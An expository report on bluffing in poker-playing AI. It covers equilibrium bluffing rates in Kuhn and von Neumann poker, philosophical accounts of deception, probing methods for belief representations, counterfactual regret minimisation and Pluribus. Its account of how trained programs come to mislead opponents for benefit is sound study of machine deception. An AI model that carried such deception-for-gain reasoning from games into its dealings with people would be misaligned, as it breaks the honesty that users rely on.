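# Bluffing and belief manipulation in game-playing AI: when does exploiting an opponent's beliefs require representing them?

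## What is a bluff, and what would count as representing an opponent's beliefs?

A player bluffs by taking an action from a weak position that players normally take from a strong one. The player gains if the opponent responds as if the position were strong. In poker, for example, a player might bet on a poor hand in the hope that an opponent with a better hand will fold, which means giving up the hand and forfeiting the money already staked. Bluffing depends on hidden information, meaning facts about the game that one player knows and another does not. In chess, both players see every piece, so no move can mislead anyone about what pieces a player has. In poker, players can't see each other's private cards, and bets are most of the evidence about what those cards are.

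Programs that learn a game only by trying to win it also come to bluff. Such a program may want its opponent to think it is strong, as a human bluffer does. Or it may have settled on betting with bad cards at a certain rate because that rate earned more than others did, with nothing inside it that corresponds to what the opponent thinks. Telling these possibilities apart takes some vocabulary from game theory and from the philosophy of deception and of representation.

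### A poker game with three cards

Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* simplifies poker enough to solve it completely. Two players each put in an ante of one unit and draw one card from a pack of three numbered 1, 2 and 3. The first player either bets one more unit or passes. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching the bet, and the higher card wins everything, or folds and loses her ante. After a pass, the second player can pass too, and the higher card wins the antes. She can also bet, and the first player must then call or fold. Bluffing here means betting with a 1, which can never win a comparison.

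A policy, which game theorists usually call a strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation a player can observe. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) explains that a player must therefore act with the same probabilities in all states she cannot tell apart. For example, a player holding a 2 must bet with the same probability whether the opponent has the 1 or the 3.

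The best response to an opponent's policy is the policy that earns the most against it. Suppose the second player, when facing a bet, folds every 2 and calls with every 3. A first player who bets with a 1 then wins one unit half the time and loses two units the other half, for an average loss of half a unit. Passing with a 1 always loses one unit, so the best response is to bluff every time. If the second player calls with every 2 as well, a bluff always loses two units, and the best response is never to bluff.

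A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, both players choose each option a third of the time (Brown and Sandholm, 2019). Kuhn found that the second player in his game has exactly one equilibrium policy. She calls with a 2 one time in three, and after a pass she bets with a 1 one time in three. The first player has many equilibrium policies. He may bet a 3 as often as he likes, provided that he bets a 1 one third as often. Bluffing is therefore part of the solution, at a definite rate that depends on the stakes. When the bet is twice the ante, the first player's equilibrium policy contains no bluffs. Bluffing in this game follows from the payoffs, although Kuhn remarked that people usually regard it as a psychological matter that mathematics cannot reach.

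Kuhn's game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy cannot lose on average against any opponent, as long as the rules favour neither seat or the players alternate seats. This condition matters because the first player in Kuhn's game loses an average of an eighteenth of a unit per deal even with perfect play.

Most of the programs discussed here learn their policies through self-play, improving by playing copies or earlier versions of themselves. Brown and Sandholm's poker program Pluribus began by playing at random and gradually shifted toward whatever had done better against its earlier strategies. Its training used no human games, and the procedure made no explicit reference to an opponent's beliefs.

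### Cards, conduct and beliefs

A player in Kuhn's game might track the opponent's card, what the opponent will do, or what the opponent believes about the player's card. These three are easy to mix up, and most of the confusion about bluffing programs comes from doing so.

In the equilibrium where the first player always bets a 3, he bets a 1 one time in three. If the second player holds a 2, she must consider the 1 and the 3 equally likely in his hand before he acts. If he then bets, she should put the chance that he holds the 1 at a quarter, because he bets a 3 three times as often as a 1. From here on, "belief" means a probability distribution over facts a player cannot see, and her belief is about which card he holds. Poker players call a distribution over every hand a player could hold, given how that player has acted, a range.

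If the first player holds the 1, he instead wants to know how often his bet will make her fold. She is equally likely to hold a 2 or a 3, always calls with the 3 and folds two thirds of her 2s, so she will fold one time in three. This is a prediction about her behavior, and he could make it by counting past hands, without considering what she thinks. But *Consistent Opponent Modeling* points out that in hidden-information games an observer cannot simply keep a tally at each of the opponent's decision points, because he often cannot tell which of them she was at. When the second player folds, her card stays hidden, so an observer may not know whether it was a 1 or a 2.

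The first player could also represent the quarter itself, the chance she gives to his having the 1. Only then would he have a second-order belief, a belief about a belief, which *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) describes as a probability distribution over probability distributions. Beliefs can be nested further. The economist John Harsanyi defined a player's "type" to include her payoffs, her beliefs about the other player's payoffs, her beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on. Research on modelling opponents covers this whole range. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes seven main methods, including models learned from an agent's past decisions and recursive reasoning such as "I believe that you believe".

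To calculate what a bluff will earn, the first player needs to know the probability that his opponent holds each card and how often she folds with it. Her belief about his card explains why she folds, but it isn't part of the calculation. Whether this also holds in larger games and against unfamiliar opponents is a harder question, discussed later.

In practice the three are also difficult to separate from outside, because they usually change together. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) trained a network, ToMnet, to watch artificial agents and predict what they would do next, then tested whether it had learned that an agent can be wrong about the world. Because ToMnet could report only predictions of behaviour, not beliefs, the paper borrowed the Sally-Anne test from child psychology, in which an agent leaves a desired object in one place and someone moves it while she is not looking. An observer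 who tracks only the object expects her to go to the new place, while one who tracks her belief expects her to go to the old one. The test is good at separating belief from fact but less good at separating belief from conduct, since an observer could pass it by using the rule that agents go back to where they last saw things.

### Deception with and without intention

On the traditional philosophical definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing her to believe something false. This sets a high bar for a bluffing program, which would count as intentionally deceiving its opponent only if something in it amounted to aiming at the opponent's belief.

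Biologists have long needed a definition of deception that doesn't require intention. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that fly down to them. Most people would call this deception without crediting the firefly with intentions about what the male believes. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis (2017) defend a definition from the philosopher Brian Skyrms that fits this case. A sender deceives a receiver when her signal misleads him and she benefits from misleading him. Benefit replaces the traditional account's intention as what separates deception from accident, because a benefit to the sender helps keep the signal in use.

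The definition also does not require the opponent to fully believe something false. In a poker example from Fallis and Lewis, a big bet may not convince anyone that the bettor has a strong hand, but may still create enough doubt to make the opponent fold. For Skyrms, a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A bluff in Kuhn's game meets this condition because the first player has the 1, and his bet lowers the second player's estimate of the probability that he has it from a half to a quarter, even though she knows how often he bluffs.

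Fallis and Lewis accept the general idea but think Skyrms's test counts too many signals as misleading. Suppose there are three equally likely states and one signal is used for two of them. The signal raises the receiver's probability for the true state from a third to a half, which sounds like good information. But it also raises his probability for one false state by the same amount, so Skyrms's test counts it as misleading. The dispute makes no difference for a second player holding a 2, because the opponent can hold only one of two cards, and anything that raises the probability of the false one lowers the probability of the true one.

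Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, go further and drop the requirement that the deceiver benefit. White lies can help the listener, and some leave the liar worse off, but they are still deception. On their account, a state is deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation (or to keep someone from getting information) and it succeeds. A thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why hearts exist. A monkey that gives an alarm call because it mistakes something harmless for a predator misinforms the others without deceiving them, because the function of such calls isn't to misinform.

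Artiga and Paternotte's examples of function come from natural selection and human design, but their account seems to extend easily to training. Self-play keeps the bet with a weak hand because it increases winnings, which happens because opponents respond as they would to a strong hand. For programs that learn from winnings, the accounts of Skyrms, Fallis and Lewis, and Artiga and Paternotte mostly agree. This report uses "functional deception" to cover all three, meaning misleading behaviour that persists because misleading others benefits the deceiver, whether or not the deceiver represents the victim's mind.

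Functional definitions have a drawback, which Martínez shows in *Deception as Cooperation* with a game that Skyrms himself used. Fallis and Lewis tell it as a story about animals. A female is equally likely to be terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic. She signals, and the male then picks a place to mate. Each pair of payoffs lists hers first, then his.

| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
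|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Their interests partly overlap. Martínez works out which arrangements are efficient, meaning that neither side could do better without the other doing worse, and picks the one midway between the best for her and the best for him. In that arrangement, the terrestrial female sends the "beach" signal 70% of the time and the amphibious female sends it 30% of the time. When an amphibious female sends it, the probability that she is amphibious drops from 0.33 to 0.30, and she gets a payoff of 10 instead of the 2 she would have got by telling the truth. By Skyrms's test, she has deceived the male. The three standard measures of accuracy that Fallis and Lewis would prefer give the same result for this signal, so their proposed fix does not help. Yet a neutral party asked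 to design a fair compromise might have chosen this arrangement.

Martínez objects to claims of manipulation and exploitation based on single signals, because what matters to both parties is the whole system of signals and responses. He does not reject the definition itself. His objection has little force in two-player poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss and there is no joint gain to share fairly. It matters much more for bargaining, and for agents that learn to signal to partners whose interests partly match their own.

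### Four grades of representation

A program that bluffs in this functional sense could be running on anything from a simple habit to a detailed model of the opponent's mind. "Represents the opponent's beliefs" can also mean several things, which call for different evidence, and four grades of representation are enough to separate them here.

A representation is *built in* if the designer wrote a part of the program to compute it. Pluribus, for example, tracks the probability that it would have reached the current situation with each hand it might hold, and it plans an action for all of those hands before it acts on the one it actually holds. An opponent who knew its strategy would arrive at roughly the same probabilities for its cards, so Pluribus contains something close to a second-order belief. Because Brown and Sandholm designed it to compute these probabilities, it isn't evidence about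 what learning produces unaided.

A representation may be *readable* from the activations, the numbers that pass through a neural network as it runs. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from those numbers. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding's first of three criteria for representing a property is that the activations carry information about it. Meeting this criterion alone is weak evidence of representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks, warns that a probe may pick up information left over from earlier processing that the network never uses again. A probe can also detect the wrong property. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe probes that seemed to detect whether a language model took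 a sentence to be true. Their accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included sentences with "not" in them. This mistake is especially likely with second-order beliefs. In Kuhn's game, the second player's belief follows from her card and the betting so far, so a probe could recover it from a network that encodes only those.

A representation is more telling if it *drives the action*. This is Harding's criterion of use, and researchers can test it by altering the activations and checking whether behaviour changes to match. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) cites Othello-GPT, a network that plays the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to find the state of the board in its activations, and when they edited that state, the network's moves changed. Such edits need controls. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that both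 the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output far more often than removing as many random features, or as many features that only the probe relied on. In a bluffing program, researchers could raise the opponent's encoded suspicion while leaving her encoded card unchanged. If the suspicion drives the action, the program should bluff less.

The most demanding grade is a representation that the program applies correctly in situations that training didn't cover. A well-trained habit gives the same answers as a real model of the opponent in every situation that training did cover. The two differ only outside those situations, for instance against an opponent who missed the last bet. Herrmann and Levinstein have a similar requirement, which they call uniformity, that the same representation should work across different subjects. Harding's criteria are looser because they apply to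 one task at a time, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this gives up much of what made the notion of representation useful for explaining behaviour in general.

The grades are not strictly ordered. A belief model built in by a designer can fail against an opponent unlike the one the designer assumed. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in images. It found parts of the network where swapping the contents changed the answer, although probes could read hardly any of the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count well, but swapping the contents had no effect on the answer.

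## Why does bluffing pay against an opponent who expects it?

At equilibrium in Kuhn's game, players bluff even though each knows how often the other bluffs. A smaller game shows why this is worthwhile. It is a case of what Ferguson and Ferguson call Basic Endgame in *The Endgame in Poker*. Basic Endgame resembles the last round of betting in stud poker when one player's hidden card decides who has the better hand.

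The pot holds one unit, and the only bet allowed is one more unit. The bettor is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand, and he knows which he has. His opponent knows the odds but can't see the hand. If he checks (declines to bet), the better hand takes the pot. If he bets, she can fold or call with one unit of her own, and if she calls, the better hand takes everything. He always bets a winning hand, because betting it never earns him less than checking, so his only decision is how often to bet a losing one. The figures that follow treat the money already in the pot as belonging to neither player.

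If he never bluffs, every bet means he has a winning hand, so her best response is to fold whenever he bets. He then collects 1 with each winning hand and nothing with each losing one, for an average of 0.5.

Suppose instead that he bets every hand. If she calls, she wins 2 (the pot and his bet) half the time and loses 1 half the time. Her average profit is 0.5 per call, so she should always call. He then wins 2 with his winning hands and loses 1 with his losing hands, which also averages 0.5.

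Now suppose he bluffs with half of his losing hands. In every four deals, on average, he bets two winning hands and one losing hand, and checks the other losing hand. One bet in three is a bluff. If she calls, she wins 2 a third of the time and loses 1 two thirds of the time, which averages zero, the same as folding. If she always folds, he wins 1 on three deals out of four, an average of 0.75. If she always calls, he wins 2 on two of the four deals and loses 1 on another, which also averages 0.75.

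The bettor does best against an opponent who responds as well as possible if he bluffs with half of his losing hands. If he bluffs with a share *q* of them, he averages 0.5 + 0.5*q* when she always folds and 1 − 0.5*q* when she always calls. She will choose the response that gives him less, and that lower average is highest when *q* is one half.

In equilibrium, the caller calls half the time, which leaves the bettor no better off bluffing than checking with a losing hand. Checking earns him 0. Bluffing wins 1 if she folds and loses 1 if she calls, so it also averages 0. If she called less often, he would bluff with every losing hand. If she called more often, he would stop bluffing, and she would lose more to his winning hands. If she always folded or always called, he could win an average of 1 per deal instead of 0.75.

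At these rates, a bluff earns nothing on average, so the whole improvement from 0.5 to 0.75 comes from the winning hands. He has a winning hand half the time. Without bluffs, it always earns 1. With them, it earns 1 when she folds and 2 when she calls, for an average of 1.5. She has a reason to call only because some of his bets are bluffs. If she did not expect bluffs, she would fold too often, and he could instead profit by betting every hand.

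### Other stakes and later bets

The same reasoning works for any pot *P* and bet *B*. Let *x* be the share of his bets that are bluffs. A call wins *P* + *B* with probability *x* and loses *B* otherwise, so calling and folding are equally good for her when *x*(*P* + *B*) = (1 − *x*)*B*. This gives *x* = *B*/(*P* + 2*B*). If she calls with probability *c*, a bluff wins *P* with probability 1 − *c* and loses *B* with probability *c*. Bluffing and checking are equally good for him when (1 − *c*)*P* = *cB*, which gives *c* = *P*/(*P* + *B*).

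| Bet into a pot of 1 | Bluffs as a share of bets | How often she calls | Bettor's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 1/3 | 0.83 |

Larger bets allow more bluffing and earn the bettor more. Ferguson and Ferguson report an unpublished result by Cutler that the bettor should always bet the maximum. Varying the size of the bet with the hand is dangerous because the opponent may learn to infer the hand from the bet.

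Neither formula includes the chance that he has a winning hand, but that chance affects how many of his losing hands he can bluff with. In an example from Friedman's *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* (1971), a player who appears to have a 25% chance of the best hand, and who can bet the size of the pot, should bluff with one in six of his losing hands. With the same bet size, if he has a winning hand more than two thirds of the time, he bluffs too rarely for her to call even if he bets every losing hand, so he bets every hand and she always folds.

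With a second round of betting, most first bets can be bluffs. Suppose he again has a winning hand a quarter of the time and can bet the size of the pot twice, first 1 and then 3. By Ferguson and Ferguson's formulas, he makes the first bet with five twelfths of his losing hands, and if she calls, he bets again with two fifths of those. Bluffs then make up five ninths of his first bets and a third of his second bets. She still calls only half the time on each round, because calling the first bet means she may face the second. His bluffing rate on the second round doesn't depend on how likely he was to have a winning hand at the start.

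### Kuhn's game and von Neumann's

The formulas also account for the numbers in Kuhn's three-card game. The antes make a pot of 2 and the bet is 1, so a quarter of the first player's opening bets should be bluffs, and the second player should call a bluff two thirds of the time. She does this by always calling when she holds the 3 and calling a third of the time when she holds the 2.

The first player's equilibrium policy depends only on *α*, the probability that he opens with a bet when he holds a 1, which can be anything from 0 to 1/3. With a 3, he opens with a bet with probability 3*α*. With a 2, he always passes at first, and if the second player then bets, he calls with probability *α* + 1/3. When *α* is 0, he never opens with a bet, so only the second player bluffs. When *α* is 1/3, he always bets a 3. For values in between, he sometimes bluffs with a 1 and sometimes underbids, Kuhn's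 term for passing with a 3.

All these policies lose 1/18 of a unit per deal against the second player's equilibrium policy. The case where *α* is 0 is the easiest to check.

| His card | Her card | After he passes | His average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | She passes | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | She bets and he folds | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | She bets one time in three, and he calls a third of those bets | +2/3 |
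| 2 | 3 | She bets, and he calls one time in three | −4/3 |
| 3 | 1 | She bets one time in three, and he calls | +4/3 |
| 3 | 2 | She passes | +1 |

The results add up to −1/3, and the six deals are equally likely, so the first player averages −1/18 per deal. Kuhn thought it plausible that the first player loses because he has to act first. If the bet is larger than the ante but less than twice the ante, the first player never bluffs and the second player still does. At exactly twice the ante, the second player has no need to bluff either, and the game is even.

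Kuhn simplified a problem that was already two decades old. In the late 1920s, according to Harford's *The poker machine* (2006), the mathematician John von Neumann tried to work out the correct way to play poker. He published his analysis in 1944 in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, written with Oskar Morgenstern. In his model, each player antes one unit and receives a random number between 0 and 1 as a hand. The first player bets or checks. If he bets, the second player can call or fold.

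Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, give the solution for a bet equal to the pot of 2. The first player bets with hands above 7/9 or below 1/9 and checks everything in between. The second player calls with hands above 5/9. The first player gains an average of 1/9 of a unit. He bluffs with his worst hands because a mediocre hand may win if he checks it, while almost any hand he bluffs with will lose if the second player calls.

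Von Neumann's bluffs differ in two ways from those in the pot-of-1 game. First, some of them earn more than checking would. A bluff earns 2/9 on average, which a hand of exactly 1/9 would also earn by checking, but a hand of 0 would earn nothing by checking. Second, he always bluffs with the bottom ninth of hands instead of deciding at random, and the random deal keeps her uncertain. Norman, in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy*, shows that this equilibrium disappears if the first player can choose among many bet sizes. In Norman's replacement, the first player bluffs at random with weak hands, and the equilibrium meets a stricter standard that also requires sensible responses to unexpected moves.

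### Does an expected bluff deceive?

In the pot-of-1 game, the opponent knows how often the bettor bluffs. Before he acts, she thinks the probability that he has a losing hand is 1/2. After he bets, she lowers this to 1/3, which is correct on average over all his bets because a third of them are bluffs. But whenever he bluffs, he does have a losing hand, so his bet has made her belief less accurate.

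Whether this is deception depends on what her beliefs should be compared with. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) describes the view, held by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, that a belief is false only if it conflicts with the prior information and the players' equilibrium policies. Her belief is consistent with both, so on this view nobody has deceived her.

Sobel instead compares each message with the others that the sender could have sent. A message is deceptive if the beliefs it produces are a mixture of the beliefs that another available message would have produced and beliefs that rule out the truth. If the bettor had checked his losing hand, she would have been certain that he had a losing hand, since he never checks a winner. After his bet, she believes there is a one-third chance that he has a losing hand and a two-thirds chance that he has a winner. Her beliefs are therefore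 a mixture of the certainty that a check would have produced and a false certainty that he has a winner, so the bluff deceives her. It also meets Sobel's further condition for a bluff, that the sender would have acted differently if the receiver had known the truth. But it isn't a lie in Sobel's sense, because a lie must be false on its accepted meaning and a bet has none.

Fallis and Lewis compare the opponent's beliefs after the bet with those she had before it. They discuss a signalling game with the same shift in belief, from 1/2 to 1/3, and conclude that it misleads the receiver on any measure of accuracy. They also think deception should be possible in poker even when the receiver knows that the sender uses it.

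Fallis and Lewis also require that the sender benefit, and equilibrium bluffs in the pot-of-1 game meet this requirement even though each earns no more than a check. They allow that a signal can persist because it belongs to an equilibrium policy, or because the policy as a whole earns more than an alternative. A policy with the right number of bluffs earns 0.75, while one without bluffs earns 0.5.

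The two tests can disagree. If he bets every hand, a bet leaves her probability that he has a winning hand at 1/2, so it cannot mislead her by Fallis and Lewis's test. By Sobel's test, betting a losing hand is still deceptive if she would have taken a check as a sign of weakness.

It is harder to say whether a bluff misleads in von Neumann's game, where the opponent learns from a bet only that the bettor's hand is not between 1/9 and 7/9. If he is bluffing, the bet triples the probability she gives to the bottom ninth of hands, which is where his hand really is. Fallis and Lewis hold that ruling out false possibilities never misleads anyone, so if the question is exactly which hand he has, the bluff is not misleading. But she needs to know whether her own hand is better. If she holds 0.6, the probability she gives to being ahead falls from 0.6 to 1/3 after the bet, even though she is ahead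 whenever he is bluffing. The bluff therefore makes her beliefs about his exact hand more accurate and her belief about who is ahead less accurate, and her money depends on who is ahead.

Fallis and Lewis accept a similar result for the predatory fireflies. Once the prey have adapted to the imitation, a mating signal only rules out that nobody is there, so they conclude that the predator's signal is no longer deceptive, although they admit that it seems deceptive. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* objects with an example in which an area contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing with probability 1/2. If mates and predators both always send the signal, it raises the probability of a predator from 1/6 to 1/3, so the prey's belief becomes more accurate when a predator is there. But the predator still exploits a signal that the prey rely on to find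 mates. Following Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, the essay takes a signal's meaning from the part of the game where sender and receiver want the same thing. On this account, a predator can misuse the mating signal even when the prey expect predators to send it.

A reader's comment on the essay gives a human example. Suppose that out of every hundred people, 49 are good and tell the truth, 49 are evil and tell the truth, and two are evil and lie. Someone who says he is good then has about a 96% chance of being good, up from 49%. The liars benefit from this even though everyone knows they exist. When a liar says he is good, the listener's probability that he is an evil liar also rises, from 2% to about 4%. But a listener deciding whether to befriend him mainly wants to know whether he is good, and she is now badly wrong about that.

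These examples make a good case that expecting deception does not always neutralise it. The receiver must also be able to undo its effect. In Sobel's example, recommendation letters overstate a candidate's abilities. Readers who fully anticipate the exaggeration can subtract it and arrive at the truth, so the letters contain lies but don't deceive. A poker player cannot correct for a bluff in this way, because it looks exactly like a bet with a strong hand. She can only lower her confidence in all of her opponent's bets by the same amount, which leaves her too suspicious of the strong hands and not suspicious enough of the bluffs.

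The charge of lying is harder to apply to poker. In a two-player zero-sum game the players never want the same thing, so under the essay's account a bet has no shared meaning that a bluff could violate. Bets still carry information because they put money at risk, and a player gains from a call with a strong hand but loses with a weak one. Free talk between such opponents would carry no information. Sobel proves more generally that bluffs, as he defines them, cannot occur in equilibrium when messages are free and affect payoffs only through the receiver's response.

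Sobel also says that deception, unlike lying, requires a theory of mind, because the sender must model how the receiver will interpret his behaviour. The formal test, though, needs only the receiver's beliefs after each message, which an observer can work out without knowing how the sender chose. The bettor in the pot-of-1 game could find his bluffing rate by calculating what his opponent earns from calling and folding. He could also try different rates against opponents who adapt to him and keep the one that performs best. In both cases he would bluff with half of his losing hands, and each bluff would lower his opponent's probability that he has a losing hand from 1/2 to 1/3.

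## How do poker programs such as Pluribus come to bluff?

Poker programs learn how often to bluff by playing against an opponent that adapts, usually another copy of the program. The standard method is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. They applied it to a simplified version of two-player Texas hold'em with about 1.6 trillion game states, roughly a hundred times as many as earlier methods could handle.

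### Counterfactual regret minimisation

A decision point is everything a player can see when she has to act, which in poker means her own cards, any shared cards and the betting so far. For each action at each decision point, CFR keeps a running total, called the action's regret, of how much more the player would have earned in training so far by always taking that action there.

To update these totals, the program first calculates a counterfactual value. It goes through every way the hand could end after the decision point and adds up

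*v* = Σ *u*(*z*) × *p*(*z*) × *s*(*z*)

Here *u*(*z*) is the player's payoff at ending *z*, *p*(*z*) is the probability that the deal and the other players' actions lead to the decision point on the way to *z*, and *s*(*z*) is the probability of getting from there to *z*. The value is called counterfactual because the sum leaves out the player's own probability of having played towards this point, so the program values the decision as if she had been trying to reach it. If the sum included that probability, a player who never reached some situation would never learn how to handle it.

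Let *v*(*a*) be the value if she always takes action *a* at this point, and *v* the value of her current policy. The program adds the difference to the action's total:

*R*(*a*) ← *R*(*a*) + *v*(*a*) − *v*

It then sets her next policy by regret matching, which gives each action a probability in proportion to its regret and ignores negative totals:

probability of *a* = *R*⁺(*a*) / Σ *R*⁺(*b*)

*R*⁺ is the regret if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the sum covers every action available at that point. If no action has positive regret, she chooses among them with equal probability.

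### Two rounds by hand

In the pot-of-1 game, the bettor always bets a winning hand, so only two decisions need training: whether he bluffs or checks with a losing hand, and whether his opponent calls or folds when he bets. Programs normally start with all actions equally likely, but in this game that is already the equilibrium, so training would change nothing. Suppose instead that he never bluffs at first and that she calls one bet in four. The program updates his strategy first, then hers.

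When he bluffs with a losing hand, he wins 1 three times in four and loses 1 otherwise, an average of 0.5. He gets a losing hand half the time, so the counterfactual value of bluffing is 0.25. Checking is worth 0, and his current policy is to check, so that policy is also worth 0. His regret is therefore 0.25 for bluffing and 0 for checking, and regret matching has him bluff with every losing hand.

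She now faces a bet on every deal. If she calls, she wins 2 half the time and loses 1 the other half, so calling is worth 0.5 on average, while folding is worth 0. She currently calls a quarter of the time, which is worth 0.125. Her regret is 0.375 for calling and −0.125 for folding, so she starts to call every bet.

In the second round, every bluff loses 1, so bluffing is worth −0.5. His current policy is also worth −0.5 because he always bluffs. His regret for bluffing stays at 0.25 and his regret for checking rises to 0.5, so he now bluffs with a third of his losing hands. She faces a winning hand with probability 1/2 and a bluff with probability 1/6. Calling is therefore worth 2 × 1/6 − 1/2 = −1/6. Her regret for calling stays at 0.375 and her regret for folding rises to about 0.04, so she now calls 90% of bets.

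| After round | Losing hands he bluffs with | Bets she calls |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 33% | 90% |
| 3 | 0% | 40% |
| 4 | 12% | 13% |
| 5 | 41% | 3% |
| 6 | 64% | 19% |

When the opponent folds too often, the bluffer bluffs more. The opponent responds by calling more often, and the bluffer then bluffs less. The bluffing and calling rates circle the equilibrium of one half each, while their averages over many rounds approach it.

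The only belief in this calculation is hers about his cards. In the second round, she gives a winning hand a weight of 1/2 and a bluff a weight of 1/6. Scaled to add up to one, these weights become 3/4 and 1/4, which are the probabilities she should assign to his having each hand after he bets. His own update uses her calling rate, not her beliefs.

### Why the average works for two players

Regret matching keeps a player's average regret below a bound that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is no greater than the sum of the positive regrets at each of her decision points, so a program can limit the total by lowering the regret at each point.

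In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low average regret, their average policies are close to an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 has earned an average of *U* per round, so player 2 has earned −*U*, and each has an average regret of at most ε. No fixed policy would have earned player 1 more than *U* + ε against the policies player 2 used, so none earns more than that against player 2's average policy. Likewise, no policy earns player 2 more than −*U* + ε against player 1's average policy, so that average policy secures player 1 at least *U* − ε. If both players use their average policies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching.

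With six players the argument fails. Opponents' policies may have varied together during training, and a policy that did well against those combinations may do worse when each opponent independently plays an average policy. Low regret then guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a coordinator recommends policies to everyone and no player gains by committing to some other policy beforehand. This is a weak standard. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013) gives an example in which the coordinator, a quarter of the time, tells a player to make a strictly dominated choice, one that is worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does.

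Gibson also proved that, under certain conditions, CFR stops making dominated choices, regardless of the number of players. This explains little about bluffing, because a bluff is better than a check if the opponent folds and worse if she calls. Neither choice dominates the other, so the proof doesn't establish how often a player should bluff.

Even an exact equilibrium would offer less protection at a table of six. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. The players are evenly spaced in every equilibrium, but there are infinitely many such arrangements. If each player independently picks an equilibrium and takes her place in it, the players will probably not end up evenly spaced. Brown and Sandholm therefore designed Pluribus to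 beat strong human players in practice rather than to find an equilibrium.

### How Pluribus chooses a bet

Pluribus plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear face up over four rounds of betting. Players can bet any amount up to all their chips. This allows too many situations to train on one by one, so the program considers only one to 14 bet sizes at a time and treats similar hands as identical in much of its calculation.

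Pluribus's training produced what Brown and Sandholm call a blueprint, a rough policy for the entire game. In each round of training, the program simulated a hand, picked one player, and went back over that player's decisions to see what the other actions would have earned. It could do this because it knew the policies of all six simulated players. Training took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, and would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. Early in training the program often "limped", entering the pot by only matching the big blind, the larger of two forced opening bets. It gradually stopped limping, as human experts advise for almost every seat. Bluffs stayed in the policy because bluffing at some rate remained profitable.

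Pluribus normally plays straight from the blueprint only in the first betting round. After that it searches for a better policy for its current situation, and hidden information causes a difficulty that chess programs don't face. A chess program can look a few moves ahead and assign a value to each position it reaches. In poker, the value of an action such as a bluff depends on how often the player takes it. The same is true in rock-paper-scissors. A player who looks one move ahead and assumes that the opponent will choose each option equally often finds that rock, paper and scissors are all worth zero. She then has no reason to avoid playing rock every time, but an opponent who noticed would switch to paper.

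Pluribus deals with this by letting every player, including itself, choose among four policies for the rest of the hand wherever the search stops. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. To make the folding version, for example, the program multiplies each probability of folding by five and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one. A player who folded one time in five now folds five times in nine. A plan does badly against the version that calls more if it bluffs too much, and against the version that folds more if it bluffs too little.

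Pluribus plans an action for every hand it could hold before it acts on its actual one. Its search balances bets with strong hands against bets with weak ones, so when Pluribus bluffs, it is carrying out its plan for a weak hand.

### The matches against professionals

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In the first, one copy played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Pluribus won an average of 48 milli-big-blinds (thousandths of a big blind) per hand, with a standard error of 25. With a big blind of $100, that average is $4.80 a hand.

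In the second format, one human played against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson played 5,000 hands each, and the copies beat them by an average of 32 milli-big-blinds per game, with a standard error of 15. Elias lost 40 per game and Ferguson lost 25, though Ferguson's result on its own could have been due to chance.

Both averages were corrected to remove much of the luck from the results. Even so, the first is less than two standard errors above zero. It was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.028) but would have narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. The second experiment gives a clearer result (p = 0.014), and the case for Pluribus is strong because the two experiments agree.

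A program can bluff well enough to beat experts without learning anything about them as individuals. Pluribus played a fixed strategy throughout. It had no information about who its opponents were and did not adjust to anything they did. The humans in the first experiment could recognize their opponents and adapt to them, because each player kept the same alias from day to day so that the others could learn their habits. Brown and Sandholm (2019) report in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that they did not try to disguise which player was the program. Pluribus's results still held fairly steady over the 12 days, which suggests that the professionals found no weakness they could exploit.

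### What the programs keep track of

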